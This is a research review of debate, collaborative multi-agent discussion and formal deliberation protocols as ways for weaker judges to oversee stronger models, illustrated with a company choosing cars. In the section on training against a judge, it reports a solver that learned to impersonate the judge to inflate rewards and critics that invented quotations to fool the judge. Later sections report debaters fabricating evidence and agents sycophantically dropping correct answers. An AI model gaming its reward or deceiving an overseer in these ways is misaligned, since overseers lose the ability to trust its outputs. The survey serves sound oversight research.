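Jiang and colleagues compared debate with a cooperative procedure, using 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two strong models disagreed and one was right. In the debates, each model had to defend its first answer. In the cooperative procedure, the two models looked for the specific point that caused their disagreement, and each could keep its answer or adopt the other's. A much weaker model, acting as judge, then gave the final answer. The table shows averages across two pairs of strong models, two judges and three sets of questions.

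| How the judge decided | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Alone | 19.6% |
| After a debate | 49.2% |
| After two independent explanations | 57.0% |
| After a cooperative discussion | 62.1% |

One of the two experts was always right, so a judge picking at random would have scored 50%. Debate did no better than this, and did worse than showing the judge two separate explanations. With stronger judges, debate scored about 3 or 4 points higher than the separate explanations.

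Always following the more accurate expert in each pair would have done better than any of the procedures, including the cooperative one. That expert was right 64.6% of the time on average before any discussion. When the experts cooperated, they nearly always ended in agreement, and the judge almost never overruled them. In more than a third of cases they agreed on the wrong answer, and the judge saw no argument against it.

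The experts also had instructions but no rewards. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models generally follow their instructions and reason reliably, and acknowledge that a dishonest model would be a problem for both procedures. Their experiment shows what happens when models are asked to cooperate, but not what they would learn if rewarded for winning.

### Training against a judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. In one version, the solver earned a reward whenever the judge accepted its answer. In the other, a copy of the solver criticised each solution and earned whatever share of the reward the solver didn't get.

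Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, it was impersonating the judge or the critic in about 90% of its solutions, for example by commenting on how well the solution had gone. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the solver's accuracy didn't collapse. The solver's peak accuracy was also slightly higher with a critic (74.7%) than without one (72.6%). It reached 77.3% when trained with an automatic answer checker.

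An opponent therefore protected the judge, but only after the researchers limited how much the critic could write. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but made subtle errors harder to explain.

The critic's reward affected its behaviour much more than its instructions did. The researchers told one critic to confirm correct solutions and criticise only serious flaws, and told another to present the strongest case against the solver. After training, both critics behaved the same way, rarely conceding and often complaining about ambiguous wording. When the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning at length, the critic invented quotations from the solver's work and the judge often believed them. When the solver was allowed to reply, it used part of its reply to accuse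 the critic in capital letters, but the weakened judge still became more reliable.

The benefits are also not guaranteed. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. Both experiments used mathematics, where a judge is more likely to catch a bad argument than on a matter of opinion.

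### Arguments too long to check

Some arguments are too long for a judge to check even if nobody pads them. So in the basic theory of debate, one debater splits its claim into smaller claims, the other picks one it thinks is false, and they repeat this until the remaining claim is simple enough for the judge. This fails if the opponent knows the argument is wrong but can't find the mistake. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras call this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), and give testing whether a number is prime as an example.

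Suppose debater A claims that 8,051 is prime. If it weren't, it would have a factor between 2 and 89, so A makes three smaller claims: there is no factor from 2 to 30, none from 31 to 60 and none from 61 to 89. The last claim is false because 8,051 is 83 × 97, which debater B can find in seconds.

Now suppose the number is a product of two large primes and hundreds of digits long, and A divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges. B can use quick tests to establish that the number isn't prime without finding a factor. B then knows that one of the 1,000 claims is false but can't tell which. If B has to pick one, it will almost certainly pick a true claim and lose, even though it was right.

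In prover-estimator debate, A, the prover, still divides up the claim, but B, the estimator, gives a probability that each part is true instead of having to find the mistake. B could say that each of the 1,000 claims is 99.9% likely true, which is consistent with one of them being false. This estimate is far too high for the false claim, but A can't exploit the error if it doesn't know which claim is false either. The two can then continue with smaller parts, and they earn rewards in every round.

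This is a mathematical proposal, and its guarantees depend on the debaters playing well, which trained language models may not do. But the problem it addresses is common. For example, a forecast of what 300 cars will cost over five years may rest on dozens of assumptions about fuel prices, repairs and resale values. An opposing agent may be able to rate its doubt about each assumption long before it can identify the wrong one.

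### Judges with preferences of their own

Almost all of these experiments used questions with a known correct answer, because researchers need one to measure accuracy. The judges had no stake in the answer, except for a small bonus for being right in some cases. The results are therefore only weak evidence about debates over preferences, such as how much fuel economy should matter relative to price.

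When the members of a group act as judges, the result also affects them. Member 2 preferred C before the debate, and an advocate for C can win member 2's vote by explaining how C benefits member 2 without mentioning how it harms member 3. If the members choose an outsider as their judge, the outsider has no such bias but must decide how much each member's preferences should count. None of these experiments tested judges on that.

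Experimenters also largely remove one source of unfairness, differences in skill between the advocates, by using two copies of the same model and swapping their sides. Members of a real group may bring agents of very different quality, and they usually hold the debate only once.

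## Rewarding agents for winning, agreeing or informing

The debaters in most of these experiments aim only to make the judge pick their answer, but a designer could choose a different aim. In the car purchase, an agent could be rewarded when the company picks its car (winning), when all the agents recommend the same car (agreeing), or when its message gives the judge new information about the cars (informing). *Towards Scalable Oversight with Collaborative Multi-Agent Debate in Error Detection* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) compared winning with informing, and a later revision added agreeing. The paper makes the comparison first in a mathematical model and then in experiments where language models look for errors in other models' work.

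### Three rewards

In the model, a question has two possible answers, only one of which is right. Two agents start with opposite answers and give their reasons. They then exchange messages, and the judge picks the answer that seems more probable from everything it has read. The procedures differ in what each agent tries to maximise.

| Procedure | What the agent maximises | Formula for agent A |
|---|---|---|
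| Competitive | The chance that the judge picks its answer | P(judge's answer = A's answer) |
| Consensus-seeking | The chance that both agents end with the same answer | P(A's answer = B's answer) |
| Collaborative | How much its message reveals about the right answer | I(right answer; A's message, given everything said before) |

The I in the last formula is mutual information, the average amount by which a message reduces uncertainty. Suppose the judge thinks cars B and C are equally likely to be the cheaper one over five years. A message that settles the question provides 1 bit, and a message based on a test that is right 80% of the time provides 0.28 bits. "Most companies buy B" provides no information if B's advocate would say it whichever car is cheaper, and neither does repeating an earlier point.

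This does not quite reward honesty. An agent that always named the more expensive car would receive the full bit, because a judge who knew its habit could reverse the answer. The formula also requires a right answer, so it doesn't apply to questions of preference.

### What the propositions prove

Chen and colleagues derive three results about how often the judge is wrong.

When the debaters compete, the judge does exactly as well as it would have done without the debate. It can always ignore the messages, so the debate can't make its decision worse. The argument that the debate can't help either is that it ends in a babbling equilibrium, in which the messages carry no information. This assumes that the debaters can't prove anything, for example by quoting a document that the judge can check.

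Under consensus-seeking, only the points that both agents accept reach the judge. A judge who sees part of a conversation can't do better than one who sees all of it, and will do worse if the missing part matters. If one agent has found a real fault in car B and the other refuses to accept it, the judge never hears about the fault. The proof compares the same messages with and without this filter, so it doesn't cover the possibility that agents who want to agree say different things.

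Under collaboration, the judge sees the whole conversation, so it does at least as well as it would without one. The paper's further claim, that the judge does strictly better whenever the messages contain any information, is too strong, because information improves a decision only if it can change it. Suppose the judge is 90% sure that B is cheaper, and a message lowers this to 80% one time in three and raises it to 95% otherwise. The message is informative, but the judge picks B either way and is still wrong 10% of the time.

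Together, the results rank collaboration first, consensus-seeking second and competition last, with ties allowed. This ranking comes partly from how the error rates are defined. Games like these can have several stable outcomes, some better for the judge than others. The competitive error rate is the judge's error rate in the worst stable outcome, while the other two are the judge's error rates in the best. If a procedure had one stable outcome in which the judge is wrong 10% of the time and another in which the judge is wrong 30% of the time, its error rate would be 30% if called competitive and 10% if called collaborative.

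Consensus-seeking would do badly if all three were judged by their worst outcome, because two agents could earn the full reward by always recommending B, which would tell the judge nothing. Collaboration would do better, since an agent that knows something loses its reward by sending uninformative messages. But this result would only show that agents rewarded for informing the judge will inform it. The difficulty is in calculating that reward, because the designer has to know how each possible message relates to the right answer, and a group that knew this would hardly need the agents.

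### Looking for errors in GPT-4's work

Chen and colleagues ran their experiments on RealMistake, a benchmark of responses in which human annotators had marked the errors. The main tests used responses by a 2023 version of GPT-4 to three tasks: writing a mathematics problem that met a list of requirements, checking a claim against evidence, and deciding whether a question could be answered. Each task had 140 responses, and about 62% of them contained an error.

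Two models judged each response separately and then debated for two rounds, with another instance of the first debater's model acting as judge. Both competing and collaborating debaters had to defend assigned answers, so even the collaborating debaters did not start with open minds. The competing debaters had instructions to win, while the collaborating debaters had instructions to test both answers, quote the requirements, adopt the other side's valid points, admit a possible weakness in their own case and state how confident they were.

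The main measure is the F2 score, which penalises a missed error four times as heavily as a false alarm:

F2 = 5 × errors caught / (5 × errors caught + 4 × errors missed + false alarms)

The table gives the average F2 score over the three tasks, as a percentage. In the vote, the two models' verdict stands if they agree and is chosen at random if they don't.

| First debater (and judge) | Second debater | Better of the two alone | Vote | Competitive | Collaborative |
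|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 | 82.2 | 81.5 | 57.3 | 86.3 |
| Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o mini | 82.2 | 81.5 | 80.2 | 86.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | Mistral | 82.2 | 74.4 | 61.0 | 86.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | Mistral | 81.7 | 73.2 | 74.2 | 83.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek-R1 | 82.2 | 79.2 | 24.9 | 82.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 81.7 | 79.0 | 57.0 | 84.7 |
| QwQ | Mistral | 71.4 | 69.6 | 46.2 | 74.4 |
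| QwQ | DeepSeek-R1 | 74.1 | 72.3 | 45.8 | 81.3 |

Collaboration beat competition in every row, and it beat the better single model in all but one. Competition did worse than the single model in every row and worse than the vote in seven of the eight. The scores have no error bars, but most of the gaps between collaboration and competition are too large to be luck. Collaboration's gains of 2 to 7 points over a single model are less certain.

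The F2 score also has a weakness on these tasks. Most of the responses contain errors, so a program that marked every response as wrong would average 89.2, more than any row in the table. The following counts of errors caught and false alarms, worked out from the published scores, are for the mathematics task, which had 87 faulty responses and 53 correct ones.

| Who decided | Errors caught (of 87) | False alarms (of 53) | Correct verdicts |
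|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini alone | 85 | 44 | 67% |
| GPT-4o mini and Llama, collaborative | 87 | 48 | 66% |
| GPT-4o mini and Llama, competitive | 57 | 27 | 59% |
| QwQ alone | 76 | 17 | 80% |
| QwQ and DeepSeek-R1, collaborative | 82 | 17 | 84% |
| QwQ and DeepSeek-R1, competitive | 47 | 10 | 64% |
| A program that marks everything as wrong | 87 | 53 | 62% |

GPT-4o mini and Llama scored high when collaborating because they rejected 135 of the 140 responses, and they were right slightly less often than GPT-4o mini alone. Collaboration had a more impressive result with QwQ and DeepSeek-R1, two models that reason at length before answering, which together caught six more errors than QwQ alone with no more false alarms. Competition did worst with both pairs, but for GPT-4o mini and Llama its deficit was 24 points on the F2 score and only 6 points in correct verdicts.

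Competition mainly made the judges miss errors, partly because the procedures differed. The collaborating agents debated only if their first verdicts differed, and otherwise their shared verdict stood. The competing agents always debated, so even when both had spotted an error, one of them had to argue that the response was fine, and sometimes the judge believed it. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of competition with the effect of reopening cases that the agents had already agreed on.

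The choice of judge mattered too. When Llama replaced GPT-4o mini as the first debater and judge, with the same two models debating the same responses, the competitive score rose from 57.3 to 80.2, while the collaborative score barely changed. Telling agents to collaborate may be most useful when the judge is easy to mislead, and a group that can't tell how good its judge is would have a reason to prefer collaboration.

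### How the conversations went wrong

Chen and colleagues found three kinds of misleading argument in the competitive debates. Some debaters invented evidence or misread the task. In one case, the response had to meet a list of requirements for a mathematics problem about a scooter, and a debater dismissed the scooter's cost as unnecessary. Others made overconfident claims, such as calling a response "fundamentally flawed", and others steered the argument towards minor points. Overconfidence also occurred in the collaborative debates.

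Consensus-seeking went wrong in a different way. In the version tested, agents read each other's answers and take up whatever seems useful, so a strong agent can adopt a weak one's mistake. With Llama and GPT-4o mini, consensus-seeking averaged an F2 score of 76.4, compared with 81.7 for Llama alone, 80.2 for competition and 86.3 for collaboration. It fell furthest behind Llama alone on deciding whether a question could be answered, scoring 60.1 against 70.0. These results contradict the theory's ranking, which puts consensus-seeking level with competition or ahead of it.

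A collaborative debate used about 13,300 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), a small increase over the 11,400 or so in a competitive one. Removing the quotations, confidence ratings and admissions of weakness lowered the collaborative score only from 86.3 to 85.6. Chen and colleagues conclude that the shared aim accounts for most of the benefit, and compare the 85.6 with a competitive score of 57.3. But the 57.3 comes from debates judged by GPT-4o mini, while the 85.6 comes from debates judged by Llama. With Llama as judge, the competitive score is 80.2, so the advantage is about 5 points instead of 28.

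These agents received instructions to win or to collaborate, but no reward. Chen and colleagues leave training on the information reward to future work. Instructions are a poor guide to what training would produce. In the mathematics experiment by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, two critics with very different instructions behaved alike after training on the same reward. In DebateQD, which selected strategies by their results, selecting for winning did about as well on new questions as selecting for truth. The experiments on error detection show that telling a language model to win a debate can make it a worse adviser, which is narrower than the theory's claim.

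### When a vote does as well

A group could also have its agents answer separately and count the votes. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) tested whether discussion improves on this. They formed ten groups of three agents from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, including groups of three identical models. Each agent answered a question, then revised its answer twice after reading what the others had written. The researchers asked the agents to treat each other's reasoning as advice, and did not tell them to win or to agree.

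The table compares the majority vote on the agents' first answers with the majority vote after the discussion, averaged over the ten groups.

| Task | Vote before discussion | Vote after discussion | Groups that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 63.9% | 60.5% | 10 of 10 |
| General knowledge | 62.2% | 58.8% | 7 of 10 |
| School mathematics | 82.1% | 82.4% | 4 of 10 |

The largest drop was in a group with one Llama and two Mistral agents, whose accuracy on general knowledge fell from 40% to 28%. Many of the other changes were within 2 or 3 points, about the size of the standard errors, so the table is better evidence that discussion often fails to help than that it usually does harm. But adding a discussion costs more than taking only the initial vote, so it wastes money if it doesn't improve accuracy.

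Wynn and colleagues found that agents frequently abandoned correct answers after reading their peers' reasoning, and tended to agree when they should have objected. They connect this to sycophancy, language models' habit of telling people what they want to hear. They also cite Yao and colleagues (2025), who found that agents disagree less as a debate goes on and that accuracy falls along with disagreement. Another study they describe, by Agarwal and Khanna (2025), had one agent state a true answer calmly and another state a false one with confidence and emotion. The judge model often chose the false answer.

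Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *M3MAD-Bench*, gave voting a larger budget. They compared discussion with a single model that answers each question five times and goes with its most common answer. Three methods involved several agents:

- Standard discussion: three agents revise their answers after reading each other's.
- Diverse discussion: three agents do the same, but each has to reason in a different way, for example by writing a program.
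- Adversarial debate: one agent has to oppose whatever the other says, for three rounds.

The table shows average accuracy on seven sets of text questions in mathematics, science, medicine and general knowledge, with up to 500 questions from each set.

| Model | One answer | Vote of five | Standard discussion | Diverse discussion | Adversarial debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 51.0 | 52.6 | 53.9 | 42.6 | 38.2 |
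| InternLM3 (8B) | 60.3 | 61.5 | 61.3 | 59.6 | 57.1 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 58.2 | 59.5 | 60.0 | 55.4 | 45.3 |
| Qwen2.5 (14B) | 65.3 | 66.0 | 67.0 | 64.8 | 63.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 66.2 | 68.2 | 68.7 | 64.9 | 60.1 |

Standard discussion beat the vote by 0.6 points on average, a difference that could be due to chance. Discussion also uses more compute, because three agents answering over two rounds write at least six responses, compared with five for the vote, and have to read each other's answers. Adversarial debate came last with every model and scored as much as 13 points below a single answer.

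Li and colleagues conclude that collaborative methods consistently beat adversarial ones. But they tested only one adversarial method, and one of the two collaborative methods also did worse than a single answer with all five models. Adversarial debate did the most damage with the weakest models. An agent that must object to everything will object to correct answers too, and weak models may have trouble recovering from this. How a method compares with a single answer also depends on the kind of question. On questions with pictures, diverse discussion had the highest average for all five models, and adversarial debate beat a single answer for two of them.

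Agents that cooperate can also mislead each other. Li and colleagues examined 100 failed cases and found that in 65, the agents had reinforced each other's wrong assumptions. In another 17, an agent had found the right answer but the final step of the procedure missed it. In some of the remaining cases, correct agents gave in to a wrong majority, and in others the discussion deteriorated into repetition.

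Chen and colleagues found that models from different companies were less likely to make the same errors, and that two copies of GPT-4o mini debating each other did worse than one copy alone. In tests by Li and colleagues, however, mixed groups mostly scored between groups using only the worst model and groups using only the best. A board whose members bring different models as agents gets some protection against shared errors, but it may do no better than if everyone used the best of those models.

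### Friendly and hostile agents

The evidence so far concerns questions with right answers, but Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, studied 50 questions of opinion, such as whether a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl. The agents were newer models, including three from the GPT-5.6 family, and debated in groups of two or three. Before each turn, an agent received a friendly instruction to seek common ground, a hostile instruction to stress-test positions and not agree without a good reason, or no instruction about tone. The agent then wrote a reply, rated how far it agreed with the message it was answering, and gave its current answer to the question.

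The table covers debates between two agents. The last column gives the share of turns, across all three tones, in which an agent changed its answer.

| Agents | Strongly agreed: friendly | Strongly agreed: no tone | Strongly agreed: hostile | Changed their answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 92.3% | 87.3% | 16.7% | 4.1% |
| Same family | 81.0% | 69.7% | 19.3% | 5.2% |
| Different families | 70.7% | 66.7% | 9.7% | 4.8% |

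The instructions changed what the agents said far more than what they concluded. In every setting, agents ended the debate with their original answer more than 92% of the time. A second model read the replies without being told the tone or the agents' own ratings, and it mostly agreed with those ratings, so the hostile agents did write more critical replies. An observer who judged these debates by their tone would overestimate how much the agents disagreed about the question.

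In another test, Qian privately instructed one agent to oppose the other's main conclusion. The share of replies that leaned towards disagreement rose from 25.7% to 76.0%, but the share of agents that changed their answer rose only from 6.4% to 7.7%. The opposition did lower one model's support for its own earlier statement, which it rated 5.5 on a scale from 1 to 7 after a forced objection, compared with 6.3 after an ordinary reply and 6.8 after meaningless filler text.

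Agents that strongly agreed with an objection to their answer switched every time in groups from a single family and 55% of the time in mixed groups. Each setting had at most 20 such cases, and an agent that has already decided to switch will naturally say that it agrees. In one case, the objecting agent pointed out how people ordinarily read the survey question, which the other agent hadn't considered. Qian suggests that agents with the same information have little to teach each other, and that designers should give them different information instead of different attitudes. The study doesn't test this idea, but the idea fits the earlier debates about hidden texts, where judges gained most when the debaters had something new to show them.

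Stating an answer also seemed to commit an agent to it. When one of the models had read only the question, it gave the option it would later choose a probability of 46%. This rose to 93% once its own answer was part of the conversation. If a group asks each agent for a recommendation before sharing the evidence, the agents may no longer be very open to that evidence.

This stubbornness seems to conflict with the findings of Wynn and colleagues, whose agents gave up correct answers too easily. The difference could be because Wynn's agents were older and mostly small models, answered factual questions, and were prompted to update their answers. Qian did not measure whether debate improved the answers, or report how often agents changed their minds under each tone. It is therefore unclear whether friendly agents changed their minds more often than hostile ones, or whether either group was right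 to do so.

### People with similar instructions

Psychologists and management researchers have given human groups comparable instructions since the 1970s. David and Roger Johnson developed constructive controversy, a procedure in which students prepare and argue opposing positions, swap sides, then drop their positions and write a joint conclusion. They compared it with debate, in which a judge picks the winner, and with concurrence-seeking, in which the group avoids disagreement and looks for a compromise.

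In the Johnsons' reviews of these studies, constructive controversy raised achievement by about 0.7 standard deviations compared with concurrence-seeking, and by 0.4 or more compared with debate. A 0.7 advantage means the average student in the controversy groups did better than about three quarters of those in the concurrence-seeking groups. The ranking is similar to the one Chen and colleagues found for collaboration. But most of these studies took place in classrooms and measured what students learned rather than whether groups chose well. Students in the controversy groups also had to argue for the other side before reaching a conclusion, so the procedure keeps some of the structure of a debate but removes the reward for winning.

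Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) studied decisions more directly by asking groups of business students to recommend a strategy for a company. Some groups discussed the case until they agreed. Others used devil's advocacy, in which part of the group criticises a proposal without offering an alternative, or dialectical inquiry, in which part of the group builds a rival proposal on opposite assumptions. Both forms of organised conflict led to better recommendations than consensus did, but members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their group's decision more readily and were more willing to work together again. These attitudes matter for a board that has to live with its decision about the 300 cars, but experiments with language models have no equivalent measure of them.

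Schwenk (1990) combined the results of many such experiments and found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than simply following an expert's advice, while dialectical inquiry had no reliable advantage. Devil's advocacy also takes less work, since the advocate only has to find the weak points of one plan.

Assigned criticism may be less useful than sincere criticism. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) compared groups that had a sincere dissenter with groups that had a devil's advocate. Sincere dissent led the others to come up with more and better solutions, even when the devil's advocate made the same arguments. People may discount an objection if they know the speaker is only playing a role. This can't be why forced opposition had so little effect on Qian's agents, because they didn't know their opponent was following an instruction.

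## Protocols for deliberating towards a joint decision

A protocol is a set of rules about which messages an agent may send at each point in a dialogue, and what each message commits the agent to. It can settle in advance what agents discuss first, when they suggest a new alternative and how they finish, all of which an instruction to cooperate leaves open.

In *The eightfold way of deliberation dialogue*, McBurney, Hitchcock and Parsons (2007) presented what they describe as the first formal framework for deliberation. In *Towards a Richer Model of Deliberation Dialogue*, Walton, Toniolo and Norman call it the leading model in artificial intelligence. The framework shows what a procedure needs for agents to look for a decision together instead of each defending their own.

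### Eight stages from question to decision

The model has eight stages. *A Framework for Deliberation Dialogues* (Hitchcock, McBurney and Parsons, 2001) set out an earlier version of them. The last column of the table applies each stage to the car purchase. The city's ban on diesel cars and the 60 cars that work in the centre are invented.

| Stage | Purpose | What the four agents do |
|---|---|---|
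| Open | Raise the governing question, which the dialogue has to answer | Agent 1 asks which model the company should buy, and the others join |
| Inform | Discuss goals, constraints, criteria and facts | They suggest price and fuel use as criteria, and note that the company wants 300 cars of one model |
| Propose | Suggest options | Agent 1 suggests B and agent 2 suggests C |
| Consider | Assess the options by the criteria | C costs €1,907 less to buy, but B uses less fuel |
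| Inform, again | Add what has come up since | Agent 3 reports that the city will ban diesels from its centre, and agent 4 that 60 of the cars will work there |
| Revise | Change the question, goals, constraints, criteria or options | Agent 1 suggests dropping the one-model constraint and buying 240 of B and 60 of D, the petrol car |
| Recommend | Ask everyone to accept or refuse one option | Agent 2 puts the mixed order forward, and all four accept it |
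| Confirm | Have everyone repeat their acceptance | All four confirm |
| Close | End the dialogue | The agents leave |

The new criterion, access to the centre, came up at the second Inform stage, and the new alternative at the Revise stage. A persuasion dialogue between an advocate for B and an advocate for C does not accommodate either, because the ban counts against both cars and neither advocate can suggest an order that includes D without giving up its own position.

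The mixed order also shows why agents need to pool what they know. Agent 3 knew about the ban and agent 4 knew where the cars would go, so neither alone could have made the case for two models. Hitchcock and colleagues point out that the best option for a group may be one that no participant has a good argument for at the start. They therefore reject the common rule in agent design that an agent may say only what it can already justify. They even see a use for whimsical or apparently random proposals, because these can lead other agents to think of something better.

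Designers have sometimes built persuasion systems while aiming for deliberation. Hitchcock and colleagues give the example of TRAINS, a 1990s project that built a computer assistant for a person scheduling rail freight. They class the system as closer to two-way persuasion. The person and the assistant discussed what to do, but the design assumed that each would prepare a plan privately and then present it to the other. It also treated the person's goal as paramount.

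### What the rules require

Only a few rules restrict the order of the stages. Open comes first and happens once. The agents must go through at least one Inform stage before the first proposal, and must make at least one proposal before they can assess, revise or recommend anything. Confirm can only follow Recommend, and once everyone has confirmed, the dialogue must close. Otherwise the agents can move to any stage at any time, which is why agent 3 could bring up the ban after hearing the proposals. They can also close the dialogue without deciding anything.

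Putting Inform before Propose may be especially useful with language models. In Qian's experiments, a model became much more confident in an option after stating it, so agents that discuss criteria before naming a car should have less of a position to defend. But the rule is easy to satisfy, since suggesting a single criterion counts as an Inform stage.

The protocol also distinguishes suggesting from asserting. An agent can suggest an option without committing itself to anything, but when it asserts something, it adds that claim to a public list of its commitments. Any other agent can then ask it to justify the claim, and it must either retract the claim or defend it in a short persuasion dialogue.

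Under another rule, an agent can declare that it prefers car B to car C only after somebody has assessed both, so that the others have something to contest. This rule is weak, because the two assessments needn't use the same criterion or support the preference. Hitchcock and colleagues illustrate their protocol with three participants discussing the health risks of mobile phones. The participants assess a ban on sales by its risk and cost, and limits on use only by their practicality. One participant then declares a preference for the ban, which the rules allow.

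A more important limit for group decisions is that everyone has to accept the outcome, which Hitchcock and colleagues assumed for simplicity. This gives each member a veto. Member 2 could hold out for C, and if the others refused to give in, the company would get no cars. Hitchcock and colleagues planned to let participants discuss the decision rule and choose another, such as majority voting.

The other limit is that participants can add criteria but can't argue about how much each should count. Hitchcock and colleagues left this to future work too, although they note that people often disagree strongly about it. The protocol can help the board discover that access to the centre matters, but it isn't much help in deciding whether fuel economy matters more than price.

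Hitchcock and colleagues make honesty part of the definition of deliberation. They expect participants to share their information and preferences, and they class a discussion as a negotiation to the extent that agents are unwilling to do so. This keeps the theory simple, but an agent that knows about the ban can stay silent without breaking any of the rules.

### Where the proposals come from

A protocol limits what agents may say but does not choose among the permitted statements. Hitchcock and colleagues list seven mechanisms a software agent would need to take part in a deliberation on its own: recognising that a decision is needed, defining the problem, proposing options, considering them, revising them, choosing one to put forward and knowing when to withdraw. They argue that agents with these mechanisms could hold a full deliberation, but they describe the mechanisms only in outline.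 They also leave open where good proposals come from and how participants would know they had found every option worth considering.

Language models make the first of these questions easier because they can write a new proposal for almost any problem, but they still need a procedure that lets them do so. In the cooperative discussions that Jiang and colleagues tested, for example, each model could only keep its own answer or adopt the other's, so there was no Propose stage. A group that used this procedure to choose a car could only pick between the first two cars suggested.

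Agents also have to take account of what they learn during the deliberation. Walton and colleagues give the example of Brian, whose scanner puts a black line down every page. He follows the steps in a troubleshooting guide, but the line is still there. His wife Anna then suggests using a soft cleaning pad on a piece of plastic he has removed, and this works. Walton and colleagues argue that the eight-stage model has no way to record, after the Inform stage, that the guide's steps have failed. A software agent acting for Brian would therefore keep proposing them. Walton and colleagues add a message for disclosing a new fact at any point before the dialogue closes.

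The 2001 rules seem to answer part of this objection, since they let participants return to the Inform stage at any time and assert a fact there. The objection applies more strongly to the systems that other researchers built on the model. According to Walton and colleagues, these systems give the agents their options at the start and don't use information from the dialogue when choosing what to propose next. Such an agent could hear about the diesel ban, accept it as true and still propose another diesel.

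Walton and colleagues also reanalysed one of their earlier experiments and report that, when new information kept arriving, sharing it during the dialogue was fundamental to better outcomes. *On the benefits of argumentation schemes in deliberative dialogues* (2012) similarly reports that agents resolved conflicts over plans, goals and norms more effectively when their patterns of argument led them to share relevant information.

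### Persuasion inside deliberation

A cooperative procedure can include a lot of argument. In *A Formal Argumentation Framework for Deliberation Dialogues*, Kok, Meyer and colleagues (2010) thought the eight-stage model captured the search for proposals well but left the conflicts between participants largely unresolved. They adapted co-author Henry Prakken's framework for two-party persuasion to handle several agents and several proposals.

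The agents begin with a goal they have all accepted, such as keeping a fleet's costs low over five years. Any agent can propose an action, and the others can question, reject or support it. Each proposal starts a tree, in which every later message replies to one earlier message and either attacks it or gives way to it. A program can work out from the tree whether the proposal currently stands. A message is "in" if no attack on it is in, or if every agent has given way to it, and "out" otherwise.

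The table follows a proposal to buy B, with an invented dispute about insurance.

| Message | Proposal to buy B |
|---|---|
| Agent 1 proposes B | In |
| Agent 2 asks why | Out |
| Agent 1 answers that B's low fuel use keeps costs down | In |
| Agent 3 objects that B's insurance costs more than the fuel saves | Out |
| Agent 4 shows that the insurance figure is for another model | In |

A proposal's status changes much as it does in the argumentation frameworks described at the start, except that a question also counts as an attack. A proposal therefore fails if someone asks for a reason and nobody gives one.

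Two features tie this arguing to the shared decision. First, an argument that answers a question about a proposal must show how the proposal achieves the common goal, and an argument that defends a rejection must show how the proposal fails to achieve it. "Member 2 likes C" is not an acceptable answer. Members express their own wishes separately, in messages that rank one option above another. Second, agents don't belong to fixed sides, so any agent can attack or defend any proposal.

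Kok and colleagues illustrate this with three agents choosing where to eat. Agent 1 proposes a pizzeria and agent 2 a bistro. Agent 2 argues that the pizzeria's toppings are dull and that the bistro has the best steaks in town, and agent 3 supports the bistro for its seafood. Agent 1 points out that the bistro no longer serves steak, but the bistro remains an option because its seafood is a separate reason to go there. Agent 3 then asks agent 2 why it thinks the toppings are dull, even though this argument against the pizzeria was helping the bistro. An agent rewarded for getting the group to the bistro would not have questioned the argument.

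Kok and colleagues require every reply to be relevant, and offer two versions of this requirement. In the strict version, a reply has to change whether the proposal stands. The looser version also accepts a reply that gives the proposal a second, independent reason to stand. Agent 3 could mention the seafood only under the looser version, because the bistro already stood on the strength of its steaks. Under the strict version, agent 3 would have had to wait until somebody defeated the steak argument. The strict rule keeps dialogues short, but a group using it could close the discussion without hearing a reason that would have changed somebody's ranking.

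When the dialogue ends, the program sorts the proposals into three classes:

- A justifiable proposal is in.
- A defensible proposal is out, but its proposer hasn't withdrawn it.
- An invalid proposal is one that its proposer has withdrawn.

Justifiable proposals rank first by default. Kok and colleagues describe them as proposals that agents questioned and successfully defended, but their formal definition also includes proposals that nobody questioned. An unchallenged proposal made at the end of a long discussion would therefore rank equally with one that had survived every objection. A designer could fix this by requiring at least one challenge to each proposal.

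The classes alone don't decide the outcome. In the restaurant example, the bistro is the only justifiable option, but agent 1 still prefers the pizzeria. Kok and colleagues leave the final choice to an authority, a vote or a formula that combines the agents' rankings with the classes. The formula could use what the group learned from the arguments, but a vote would reflect it only if the voters took it into account.

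Unlike the eight-stage model, the framework also requires the agents to fix their common goal before they start, and doesn't let them revise it or argue about values. Kok and colleagues planned to add these abilities later. In the car purchase, the agents could propose an electric car at any point. But if their agreed goal was low cost, the diesel ban would matter only for what it cost the company, and a member who cared about clean air couldn't argue on that basis.

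The rules also do not stop an agent from obstructing the discussion. Kok and colleagues acknowledge that an aggressive agent could question everything, and that no agent is ever obliged to accept a claim. Agents may have personal interests that conflict with the common goal, so the framework assumes less good will than the eight-stage model. But it only counts the attacks that agents make, so a false claim stands until an agent challenges it.

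### Simulations of arguing and not arguing

The best-known test of deliberation is a simulation by Black and Bentley. Pairs of agents that exchanged arguments scored higher than pairs that silently looked for an action both already found agreeable. Across 1.8 million runs, the silent search failed more than half the time, while up to 90% of the dialogues ended in agreement, depending on the numbers of arguments, values and actions. Whenever the silent search succeeded, the arguing agents also reached an agreement.

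Arguing also led to better agreements. Agreements reached through dialogue were more likely than those reached by silent search to be ones that would have satisfied both agents after they had pooled all their arguments. The silent search produced the better outcome in fewer than 3% of runs. But when there were only two possible actions, the two procedures produced equally good outcomes more often than arguing produced a better one. A group that has narrowed its choice to two cars may therefore gain less from deliberating than a group choosing among ten.

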